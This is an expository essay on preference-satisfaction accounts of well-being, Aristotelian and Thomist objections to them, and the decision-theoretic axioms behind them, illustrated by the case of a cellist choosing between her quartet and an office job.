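# Preference-satisfaction accounts of the good and the Aristotelian and Thomist critique of them

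## What is in dispute: preferences, desires and goods

According to preference-satisfaction accounts of the good, a person's life goes well to the extent that the world turns out as she prefers. Many economists have worked with some version of this view since the middle of the twentieth century, as have many utilitarians, the moral philosophers who judge acts by how much well-being they produce. In a related theory of choice, a rational person takes the option she ranks highest. The oldest opposition comes from Aristotle and from Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian who adapted much of Aristotle's ethics. For Aristotelians and Thomists, a desire is a response to something that looks good, and the person may be mistaken about whether it is. The Scottish-born philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave this tradition its best-known modern form. In *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* (2016), he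 emphasized the families, schools and workplaces in which people learn what to want.

The two sides often fail to answer each other's arguments, because they use the same few words differently and because the view that the Aristotelians attack combines at least four separate claims.

### The vocabulary, and a case

Ana plays the cello in a string quartet that rehearses most weekday mornings and earns little. An insurance company offers her an office job at about twice her income, but the hours would force her to leave the quartet. When friends ask, she says she would rather keep playing. Yet three times in the past year she has sent a substitute to one of the quartet's concerts to take better-paid studio work.

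The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular agent ranks one thing above another. Because it is subjective, "Ana prefers the quartet to the office" can be true whichever of the two is better. A preference is also comparative, unlike a desire, which is an attitude of wanting directed at one object or state of affairs. Ana can strongly desire both to play Beethoven and to have a pension, but only a preference between them settles which she would give up if she could not have both.

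People usually rank states of affairs rather than the goods themselves. Someone's preference between a load of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter, and Ana's ranking of the salary likewise depends on what she would do with it. Ana may also rank the office ahead on money and the quartet ahead on music. When economists speak of her preference, they normally mean her ranking all things considered.

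An observer can learn people's preferences by asking about them (stated preferences) or by inferring them from choices (revealed preferences). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice alone and to drop mental states from economics, though most economists have not followed him that far. An observer can infer a preference from a choice only by knowing what the chooser believed. If Ana took studio work because she thought she could not otherwise pay her rent and stay in the quartet, her choice is evidence that she ranks playing in the quartet above money, though it looks like evidence of the opposite. People also have preferences about outcomes they cannot choose, such as which prize they win in a lottery, and an observer has little evidence of these except what people say.

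In this literature, a preference is satisfied if the preferred state of affairs comes about, and nothing else is required. The term misleads most newcomers because "satisfaction" ordinarily means a feeling. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, says explicitly that the person need not feel anything, or even know that the state of affairs has come about. Heathwood repeats a case from Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's desire is satisfied, though he feels nothing. A person can also feel satisfied when their preference has not been. Suppose Ana leaves her quartet, wanting it to survive, and it breaks up. If her old colleagues tell her that it is thriving, she feels satisfied even though her preference is unmet.

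Parfit meant the stranger as an objection, since it is hard to believe that a recovery he never heard about made his own life go better. Some defenders therefore count only satisfactions the person is aware of. This restriction is also open to objection, because it implies that a spouse's affair does a person no harm so long as it stays hidden and changes nothing else in their experience.

### Three families of theories

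Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being, of what is ultimately good *for* a person, into three families, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A standing objection to hedonism is that many people would refuse to plug into the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give its user any experiences she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while she in fact wrote nothing.

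Desire theories, which include preference-satisfaction accounts, can readily explain the refusal. The would-be novelist wants to write the novel, and on the machine she does not write it.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Philosophers usually place Aristotle's account of flourishing, which means living and acting well as a human being, in this third family. The word "list" is awkward here because Aristotelians also explain why things belong on the list, namely that they develop or complete human nature.

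The explanation of why things are good matters more than the list of goods. A preference theorist and an Aristotelian may agree that friendship is good for Ana and still disagree about why. The preference theorist says it is good for her because she wants it. The Aristotelian replies that she wants it because she sees that it is good, and can cite Aristotle's remark in the *Metaphysics* that desire follows opinion rather than the reverse. Most of their disputes over particular cases stem from this disagreement about whether the desire explains the good or the good explains the desire.

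### From Hobbes to the economists

The modern preference theory developed from earlier accounts of the good in terms of desire and pleasure. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), wrote that whatever a man desires is what "he for his part calleth good", and that nothing is good simply and absolutely, apart from the person who uses the word. He also broke with Aristotle by denying that there is any greatest good or final aim of the kind found in "the books of the old moral philosophers". Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined the good by pleasure instead of desire: something is in a person's interest if it adds to the sum of that person's pleasures or reduces the sum of pains. Economists adopted this view but found that they could not measure pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that without an accurate measure, social scientists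 should settle for the order in which people rank things. In 1920 A. C. Pigou still treated welfare as a state of consciousness but approached it through desires, which money could measure. Later welfare economists dropped the state of consciousness and treated preference satisfaction as well-being itself. In 1977 John Harsanyi, an economist who built a utilitarian ethics on this basis, called a person's own wants and preferences the "ultimate criterion" of what is good for that person. Economists turned from pleasure to preferences largely because pleasure was hard to measure. That difficulty gives them a reason to study preferences, but it does not show that a good life consists in satisfying them.

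### Four claims

The view that came out of this history usually arrives as a package. It contains at least four claims:

1. People in fact act so as to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences.
2. Rational choice consists in doing this consistently.
3. What is good for a person is the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. Morality, or public policy, should maximise the satisfaction of preferences across people.

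Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list four similar theses in their own field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes the preference-based approach as the dominant technical paradigm there. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call their theses a cluster of views and not a unified theory, and the same is true of the four above. Writers have long combined such theses without distinguishing them. Bentham says on his first page that pleasure and pain both determine what people will do and show what they ought to do. More recently, two economists wrote that one policy is better for an individual than another if and only if the individual would choose it, a claim that Hausman (2012) quotes and rejects in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*. Their sentence treats a fact about what someone would choose as a fact about what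 is good for that person, without an argument connecting the two.

The first claim is psychological. A preacher could accept it entirely and think it explains why so many lives go badly. It also doesn't imply that people are selfish, because, as Edward Skidelsky points out in his review of MacIntyre's book for *Commonweal* (2017), the preferences may include preferences for social justice and world peace, or for having different preferences.

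The evidence against the first claim, read as a literal description, is considerable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite decades of psychological research in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge very small and very large probabilities, and settle for what is good enough. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that, without assumptions about what kinds of mistake people make, we cannot use their behaviour to rule out even the absurd hypothesis that they are *minimising* the satisfaction of their preferences. So the claim is either doubtful or, if its defenders may call any choice that doesn't fit it a mistake, very hard to test.

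None of this counts against the third claim, because someone who thinks Ana's good is the satisfaction of her preferences has good reason to admit that she may choose badly.

The claim about rationality concerns the form of a person's preferences. If Ana ranks the quartet above the office and the office above teaching, she should rank the quartet above teaching. But the claim doesn't imply that any of these is worth wanting. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose chief aim is to count blades of grass on well-kept lawns, and that person's preferences could be perfectly consistent. An Aristotelian can therefore accept that consistency is part of being rational but deny that it is all of it. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, allows that satisfying partly inconsistent preferences may make a person better off, so a defender of the third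 claim need not require perfect consistency.

Taken together in their simplest forms, the first and third claims imply that self-sacrifice is impossible. Suppose Ana refuses the job purely so that the other three players can carry on, knowing exactly what she will give up. This looks like self-sacrifice. But if people always do what they most prefer, she most preferred to refuse. And if getting what a person most prefers, with full information, is what is best for that person, then refusing was best for Ana and she sacrificed nothing. Heathwood takes this argument from the philosopher Mark Overvold, and replies to it by adding up satisfactions over a whole life. The outcome Ana most prefers may still leave more of her other desires unsatisfied than the office job would have, in which case she really has given something up. This reply works, but only by allowing what a person chooses to differ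 from what is best for her.

Some critics dispute only the third claim. Hausman denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even informed and rational ones. In an earlier article, *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) gave two reasons: people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. The second reason has less force against theories that count only informed preferences, but the first applies however well informed people are, as Ana's refusal shows.

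Someone who rejects the third claim can still consult preferences. Hausman and McPherson think that preferences remain good though fallible evidence of what benefits people, so a government might still aim to satisfy as many as it can. Sarch (2015) replies in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that this defence of welfare economics is not yet complete. It is easier still to accept the third claim without the fourth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on well-being, no theory of well-being has direct moral implications by itself. One could hold that Ana's good is the satisfaction of her preferences and also that the state should protect everyone's rights, or help the worst off first, even where total preference satisfaction is lower as a result.

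MacIntyre is unusual in rejecting all four. Against the first, he argues (in Skidelsky's account) that preference maximising describes people in one kind of society and not human beings as such. Against the second, he objects that rational choice theory is a guide to maximising satisfaction whatever people's preferences are for, according to the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* column. Against the third, he sets human flourishing as the standard for comparing courses of action, and Richard Kraut's review of *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* quotes his thesis that agents do well only if they act on desires "whose objects they have good reason to desire". Against the fourth, he replaces the greatest total with the common good, meaning goods that people can achieve and enjoy only as members of a group or participants in an activity. These arguments are separate, and some may succeed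 where others fail. The psychological evidence that refutes the first claim, for example, gives almost no support to his case against the third.

### Two ways of asking about Ana

To find out what is good for Ana, a preference theorist starts by asking whether she prefers, all things considered, the life with the quartet or the life with the salary. Her answer to her friends and her record of studio work are both evidence, and the theorist has to reconcile them. Most theorists would then check whether she knows what the office work is like day to day and how long the quartet can last on its present fees. If she has never done a desk job, her present ranking may rest on a guess. Versions of the theory that count preferences about other people would also include her hopes for the other players. The theorist never has to decide whether chamber music is a better thing to spend a life on than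 insurance.

An Aristotelian starts with what Ana would be choosing, and so asks what the money is for. If it is for a child's education or an end to constant worry, those are real goods, and the Aristotelian will want to know how they fit with the rest of her life. If she cannot say what it is for, that is a reason to doubt the desire. The Aristotelian also asks how playing in the quartet has shaped her, and what she would lose the ability to do or appreciate by leaving. The decision may not be hers alone. MacIntyre, in a passage from his book reproduced on the website On Work, criticises almost all contemporary moral theorists for assuming that a moral judgement answers the question "How am I to act?" For a cellist in a quartet, some of the goods at stake exist only in what the four players do together, so an Aristotelian would expect her to think the matter through with the other three.

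Both inquiries could lead to the same advice, but they differ if Ana learns everything there is to know about the job, thinks it over calmly, and still prefers to take it. The preference theorist then holds that her preference settles what is good for her, while the Aristotelian can still ask whether she is right to prefer the job.

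## The preference-satisfaction account of a person's good

Suppose Ana, calm and well informed, takes the insurance job, and a friend insists that the quartet would have been better for her. The friend may have a point if Ana still misses the quartet. But if she doesn't, and nothing about it would appeal to her however long she thought it over, it is hard to see how it could have been good *for her*. Much of the case for the preference-satisfaction account starts from this difficulty.

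### The resonance argument

The American philosopher Peter Railton put the thought in its standard form in 1986. As Heathwood quotes him, what is intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement. It leads to the preference-satisfaction account in four steps:

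1. Something can be good in itself for a person only if she finds it attractive, or would if she were rational and aware.
2. Wanting something is the plainest way of finding it attractive.
3. So what is good in itself for her must be connected with what she wants, or would want under those conditions.
4. The simplest explanation of this connection is that things are good for her because she wants them.

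The words "in itself" are needed because a vaccination can be good for a child who hates needles, given what it prevents. Heathwood suspects that many people, including Railton, accept the first step simply because it seems right, finding it hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that will never appeal to her. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, illustrates the appeal with a painter whose poverty and constant rejection make him miserable, but who firmly judges that his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. Even Plant, who ultimately rejects the view that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, finds it uncomfortable to tell the painter he is wrong.

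The fourth step is the weak one. The first three require only that a good connect with a person's wants, so an Aristotelian can accept them and still hold that people want things because they are good. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, points out that if "rational and aware" may cover a complete change in someone's attitudes, most theories of well-being can meet the requirement, and it no longer helps in choosing between them. Mariqueo-Russell therefore favours limits on how far the imagined person may differ from the real one.

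Tight limits are also a problem for some desire theories. James Griffin observed that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated its taste, but that giving him caviar now, while his palate is untrained, would not benefit him. A theory that counts only fully informed desires seems to imply that it would. The requirement also does not clearly favour desire theories over hedonism, since pleasure engages nearly everyone. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, finds little agreement on what the requirement means and argues that hedonists should adopt it as well. The argument is best used against any theory on which something could be good for Ana even if it would never move her at all.

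### The argument from variety

People differ greatly in what engages them. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, borrows Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think clearly in great pain than be euphoric and confused. Another patient might just as reasonably have asked for the drugs. A theory that always ranks clear thought above comfort seems wrong about the other patient, and a theory that counts only how pleasant an experience is seems wrong about Freud. The preference theorist gets both cases right by holding that what is best for each patient is what he prefers.

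The rule extends easily to other creatures, since anything that can have desires can do well or badly by this standard. Mariqueo-Russell counts it as an advantage that a desire theorist needs neither a separate standard for each species nor a way of deciding which standard applies to which. The theory can also explain why some goods look universal. Knowledge and friendship benefit nearly everyone because nearly everyone wants them. Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that these goods would not benefit a person with no interest in either as that they would.

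Variety alone is weaker evidence for the preference account than this suggests, though. A wrestler and an invalid need different diets, but their preferences are not what make those diets good for them. To support the preference account, the cases must involve people with the same needs, abilities and circumstances who differ only in what they want. Freud and the other patient may be such a pair, but an Aristotelian would probably first ask whether the other patient also had work he could still do.

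### Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi defined preference autonomy as the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good for him. He held that preference utilitarianism is the only form of utilitarianism consistent with this principle.

Harsanyi thought hedonistic utilitarians relied on an outdated psychology in which people do everything to gain pleasure or avoid pain. He replied that when he gives a friend a present, his main purpose is to please the friend, not himself. Even someone who wants something for himself, such as a good job or the solution to a problem, may care more about the thing than about the feeling it brings. In any case, Harsanyi thought, a moral theory has no reason to settle in advance whether people always seek pleasure.

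His other target was the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, whose view Harsanyi calls ideal utilitarianism. Moore measured a person's good by the amount of "mental states of intrinsic worth" in it, such as those involved in science, friendship and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi objected that people clearly do not live only for such states, and that it is then hard to see how anyone could prove that they should. Moore also held that the worthy states can be identified by their special "nonnatural qualities", but Harsanyi saw no evidence that such qualities exist.

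These objections are weaker than they look. A hedonist can admit that people pursue many things besides pleasure and still hold that only pleasure is good for them. The demand that Moore prove how people should live presupposes that a theory of the good must start from what they already aim at, which Moore and the Aristotelians deny. The case for the preference-satisfaction account therefore rests mainly on preference autonomy itself, and the best support for that principle is the resonance requirement.

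Harsanyi did not think that every want deserves to be satisfied. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which appear in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion, from his "true" preferences, which he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. Suppose Ana chooses the office because she has misread the pension terms, and would otherwise choose the quartet. Her manifest preference is for the office, but her true preference is for the quartet. Harsanyi argued that when we say someone wants what is bad for him, we can only mean that what he is now trying to achieve conflicts with his own deeper preferences.

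Heathwood defends a simpler theory that counts people's actual desires. He imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. On his view, eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires, such as going on a hike. The theory can therefore explain why eating the pie is a mistake without appealing to what he would want if he were ideally informed.

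### From one person's good to society's

Harsanyi needed an account of each person's good because he wanted to add people's goods together. He asked how someone would choose between two social systems if she had an equal chance of occupying any position in either. Self-interest could not bias this choice, so Harsanyi treated it as a moral judgement. He traced the idea to Adam Smith, who described the moral point of view as that of an impartial but sympathetic spectator.

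According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the chooser should multiply the utility of each position by its probability and pick the system with the highest total. Utilities here are numbers that measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. With *n* positions, each has a probability of 1/*n*, so the quantity to maximise is the average:

W = (1/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ), or W = (1/n)Σuᵢ

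In a society of three people, the choice might look like this:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| System B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Harsanyi's rule selects A, even though Person 3 does much worse under A. Rawls imagined a very similar choice but thought people should make the worst position as good as possible, which selects B. Harsanyi called Rawls's rule highly irrational.

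Harsanyi also derived the rule without the imaginary lottery. Suppose that each person's preferences, and those of someone making moral judgements, meet the usual standards of consistency. Suppose also that this judge ranks A above B whenever at least one person prefers A and nobody prefers B. Harsanyi proved that the judge must then rank societies by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with all the weights positive. If the judge must also treat everyone alike, the weights are equal. For a population of fixed size, maximising the sum also maximises the average.

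Both derivations assume that one person's utilities can be compared with another's, and the rule's verdict can depend on how they are compared. Person 1's choices don't fix the size of the units. If we halve all of Person 1's numbers, Person 1 still ranks every option and gamble as before. But the average for A falls from 50 to 35, while the average for B falls only from 45 to 37.5, so the rule now selects B.

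Harsanyi answered that people make such comparisons all the time and often cannot avoid them. A family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. He thought we make these comparisons by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes, education and background, and asking how much satisfaction each option would bring. This relies on what he called the similarity postulate, which says that once we have allowed for such differences, other people's basic reactions are much like our own. Nobody can test the postulate directly, but Harsanyi argued that we already depend on it when we believe that other people have feelings, so it would be illogical to reject it when we compare their satisfaction.

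The comparison with other minds gives good reason to think that a hungry child gains more from the nut than a full adult does. It helps less in the cases that distinguish preference utilitarianism from hedonism. The imagined observer asks how much satisfaction or dissatisfaction an option would bring, which sounds like a question about feelings, yet Harsanyi had insisted that people want many things for reasons other than the feelings they bring. If Ana wants the quartet to outlive her, imagining her satisfaction will not show how much that preference should weigh, though her willingness to take risks for it might. Harsanyi used risks this way when he said that someone who had risked his life to get a university education surely attached very high utility to it. But that measures the education only against the other things this person wants, not against what other people want.

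Harsanyi also argued that some preferences should not count towards social utility even if they are fully informed, and he named sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our obligations to others rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. For Harsanyi, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has "no claim for a hearing".

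This restriction is attractive, but it doesn't follow from preference autonomy, and it doesn't settle what is good for the malicious person himself. Parfit imagines someone whose fully informed preference is for a life of causing as much pain as he can without being caught. Harsanyi can exclude this preference from the social sum, but preference autonomy gives no reason to deny that satisfying it is good for the sadist. It is also unclear which preferences the restriction should exclude. Resentment, for example, may be a response to real injustice, and Harsanyi acknowledged that utilitarians still lacked a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

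### All of a person's desires, or the whole life she prefers

"What she prefers" can mean everything Ana wants or only what she wants for her life as a whole. On what Parfit calls a summative theory, each satisfied desire adds to her well-being in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts from it. On a global theory, the only preferences that count are those about her whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole.

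Parfit distinguishes the summative and global theories with the example of an addictive drug. Someone injects you with it, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose brings no pleasure, and missing it would hurt, but you will always have a free supply. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and your wish not to be an addict has a strength of 100. If we count each desire once, the summative theory implies that after eleven mornings the injection has made you better off, by 110 to 100, which hardly anyone believes. On the global theory you are worse off, because you would prefer a life without the addiction even after considering the desires you would satisfy each morning.

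A summative theorist might ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit shows that this excludes too much. Someone in agony strongly desires that it stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the revised theory would imply that the agony is not bad for him. Heathwood suggests a more promising reply, which is to count only desires for things that the person finds truly appealing. This excludes the desire for the drug, because the person does not find the drug truly appealing.

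Parfit's other case compares fifty superb years with an endless life barely worth living, in which each day brings a few small pleasures. Each of those days satisfies some desires, so on the summative theory enough of them must outweigh the fifty years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be the better life.

Global theories also have difficulties. Animals and some severely disabled people cannot form preferences about whole lives, and many other people never do, yet their lives can go well or badly. Plant also argues that the global theory is really the view that well-being consists in judging one's life to be going well, and that a person could then make her life excellent just by deciding that it was. A global theorist can answer that a preference to have written a novel is satisfied only if she has written it. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but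 she could still change her preference to something she has already done, much as people adapt their wants to what they can get.

Only summative theorists can use Heathwood's explanation of self-sacrifice from the previous section, which is that the outcome Ana most prefers may satisfy fewer of her desires in total. On the global version, the best life for Ana is the one she prefers on the whole, so if she prefers to stay for the other players' sake, staying is again best for her. Global theorists can avoid this result by setting aside her preferences about other people, but they then have to explain which preferences are about her own life.

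### Remote and self-defeating desires

The same question arises with Parfit's example of a stranger who recovers from a disease without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit suggests that the desire theorist could count only desires about one's own life, a version he calls the Success Theory. On this theory, the stranger's recovery does not benefit Parfit, because it is not part of Parfit's life.

On the Success Theory, a person's life can go worse because of things he never learns about. Parfit imagines being an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the theory does not count the exile's own life as going worse. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, he has failed at one of the things he most wanted to succeed at, and his life has gone worse although he will never know it. Parfit adds that it should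 make no difference if the children's lives go badly only after he has died, since death merely guarantees that he won't find out.

It is difficult to say exactly which desires are about one's own life. Overvold counted a desire only if the person had to exist at the time for its object to come about. This excludes the stranger's recovery, but Heathwood notes that it also excludes a devoted fan's desire that her team win, and a win seems good for her if she cares about it intensely. Some philosophers accept that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go slightly better. The Success Theory seems preferable, even if it is unclear exactly which desires it counts, because it explains why the exile's failure as a parent matters to how his own life has gone.

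Another objection is that the desire theory may lead to a contradiction. A man might loathe himself so much that his only desire is to be badly off. If he is badly off, his desire is satisfied, so the theory implies that he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is badly off.

A summative theorist can reply that real people have other desires, and that these usually determine whether they are badly off. Suppose that someone is badly off when his total is below zero, that the man's other desires come to −10, and that his wish to be badly off has a strength of 3. Then he is badly off, his wish is satisfied, and his total is −7, which involves no contradiction. The paradox returns only if his other desires add up to nearly zero. If they came to −1, his total would be 2 if he were badly off and −4 if he were not, so both cases would be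 contradictory.

The desire theorist can also reply that the remaining problem comes from self-reference, as it does in the sentence "this sentence is false". Someone whose only desire is that none of her desires be satisfied creates the same puzzle on any view of well-being. This reply is fair, but it forces the desire theorist to treat the self-loathing man's unhappy but intelligible wish as paradoxical. A hedonist finds no paradox in his case, because he is badly off if he suffers more than he enjoys.

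### Hare, Singer and the return to pleasure

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare came to preference utilitarianism through a theory of moral language. As Peter Singer explained in 80,000 Hours' *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, Hare thought that moral judgements are prescriptions and so, like commands, are neither true nor false. They differ from ordinary commands because whoever makes one must be willing to apply it universally. Someone who says that it is right to cheat customers must also prescribe this for the case in which she is the customer, so she must give the customer's preferences the same weight as her own. In a paper printed just before Harsanyi's in a volume on utilitarianism, Hare held that people harm his interests if they cheat him without his knowing, because he very much wants this not to happen.

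Hare counted only the preferences a person has at a given time about that same time. Heathwood tests this with someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. Under Hare's rule he can stay on the ground, which seems right. But if he then spends years regretting that he didn't jump, perhaps he should have forced himself to, and the rule doesn't count those regrets. It also excludes most preferences about one's whole life, since these concern times other than the present.

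Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, followed Hare for much of his career. In an interview with The Sun Magazine, he called the traditional focus on pleasure and pain a little too narrow. He instead judged consequences by whether they fulfil or thwart the preferences of everyone affected, including animals. He expected this view to agree with the traditional one in many cases, because most sentient creatures have a strong preference not to suffer.

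Singer later gave up this position. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) dates his first doubts to about 2011, when he was finishing the third edition of his *Practical Ethics*. Discussions with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, his co-author on *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), then persuaded him that hedonistic utilitarianism was easier to defend. He connects this change with having come to believe that ethical judgements can be objectively true, which had led him to abandon the theory from which he and Hare had derived preference utilitarianism.

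Singer writes in *Twenty Questions* that he had long felt that the meanings of moral words were too thin a basis for his views. He had believed that practical reasoning must start from a desire, until Parfit's arguments helped persuade him that there are objective reasons. The "final push" came from de Lazari-Radek's criticism of preference utilitarianism, which drew on the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, and from her response to Nozick's experience machine.

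Not all of these reasons count directly against the preference account. Without Hare's theory of moral language, Singer lost his own argument for preference utilitarianism, but Harsanyi had reached much the same view without it. The belief in objective reasons is a stronger objection, because it undermines the idea that things are worth pursuing only because someone wants them. Yet it supports an Aristotelian account of the good at least as well as it supports hedonism. The experience machine matters most to the choice between the preference account and hedonism. The usual reaction to it has been one of the main reasons for favoring desire theories, and if de Lazari-Radek's response succeeds, it no longer gives them that support.

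## Decision theory: action as the choice of the most preferred option

Harsanyi's sums depend on numbers that measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. He took these numbers from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. The theory also underlies the first two claims of the preference-satisfaction package, that people act to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that rationality consists in doing so consistently. Aristotelians often object that this portrays people as selfish calculators. Decision theorists reply that their mathematics is neutral about what people want and why.

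### What a representation theorem proves

Ana ranks the quartet above the office job and the office job above unemployment. Any three numbers in descending order, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, record this ranking equally well. A representation theorem states the conditions under which numbers can represent someone's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the simplest one, for a finite set of options. Numbers can record a person's ranking of the options if and only if she can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle.

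These numbers show only the order, so averaging them makes no sense. Suppose one gamble offers even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But if we renumber the top outcome from 5 to 10, the order stays the same and the second gamble now averages 5. To assess risky choices we need numbers whose gaps mean something. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, obtained such numbers by considering people's preferences among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

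1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Continuity.** If she ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
4. **Independence.** If she likes A at least as much as B, this doesn't change when we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both.

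The theorem says that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the same probability-weighted sum that Harsanyi used to compare social systems:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

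To apply the theorem to Ana, we arbitrarily set the utility of the quartet at 1 and that of unemployment at 0. We then offer her a choice between the office job for certain and a gamble that lets her keep the quartet with probability *p* but otherwise leaves her unemployed. If *p* is 0.95 she gambles, and if it is 0.1 she takes the office job. According to the continuity axiom, there is a probability in between at which she is indifferent. If that probability is 0.6, the utility of the office job is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

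Now suppose Ana faces an even gamble between the quartet and the office job. Independence lets us replace the office job with the gamble she likes just as much. Half the time she gets the quartet, and the other half she gets a 60% chance of it, so her overall chance of the quartet is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The even gamble therefore has a utility of 0.8. We can reduce any other gamble over these outcomes to a single chance of the quartet in the same way, provided that Ana cares only about the overall odds and not about how many stages the gamble has. She then prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance. This is the central idea of the proof, and it lets us predict her preferences. For instance, she should prefer the even gamble to a 75% chance of the quartet with a 25% chance of unemployment.

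Because the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, the figure of 0.6 does not mean that the office job is 60% as good as the quartet. If we set unemployment at 10 and the quartet at 60, the office job gets 40 and every comparison between gambles stays the same. The relative size of the gaps also stays the same, with the step from unemployment to the office job one and a half times the step from the office job to the quartet. Even this ratio may partly reflect Ana's attitude to risk. A more cautious cellist who would enjoy each job exactly as much as Ana might refuse to give up the office job for less than a 90% chance of the quartet, and the office job would then get 0.9 on the original scale.

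In real life nobody tells Ana the odds. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for such cases. It uses a longer list of axioms and derives a person's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. For example, if Ana would rather stake a prize on the quartet surviving the year than on its breaking up, she must think survival more likely.

The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose Ana owns an old cello, would swap it for a French one, and would swap the French one for an Italian one, yet prefers the old cello to the Italian one by enough to pay $100 for the exchange. After three trades she has her old cello back and is $100 poorer, though she agreed to every step. The argument for continuity is less direct. Many people say they would accept no risk of death, however small, to gain $10, but they would cross a street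 to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Completeness is more doubtful, since Aristotelians deny that all goods share a scale and many decision theorists think a rational person may have no view about some pairs of options. People most famously violate independence, as the Allais choices below show.

### Saints and Aristotelians

None of the axioms mentions money, pleasure or self-interest. A nurse who cares only about her patients can satisfy all four, and so can a miser. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Reason and Preference*, say that the interests in the theory always belong to a self but "need not be interest in oneself". The theorem also assumes nothing about how people arrive at their rankings. Suppose Ana puts the quartet first because she has thought about what a good human life requires and concluded that music belongs in hers. Her utilities then record that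 judgement without offering a rival explanation of why the quartet is good. An Aristotelian who ranks every option by how far it contributes to flourishing can have a utility function too.

This reply is correct about the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a utility function can even reflect moral rules about kinds of action, because the description of an outcome may include that the person lied to bring it about.

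Absolute prohibitions are harder to fit into decision theory. Many Thomists hold that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, whatever else is at stake. Representing this as a preference so strong that no benefit could make up for any chance of a killing would violate the continuity axiom. It would also have the absurd result of ruling out driving to work, which carries a small chance of killing someone. A Thomist would answer that the prohibition concerns what people intend and not every risk they run. This seems right, but it suggests that the prohibition removes options before the ranking begins. Decision theory could then describe how a Thomist chooses among the remaining options, but she would already have done the most distinctive part of her reasoning in ruling out the others.

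### Choices or states of mind

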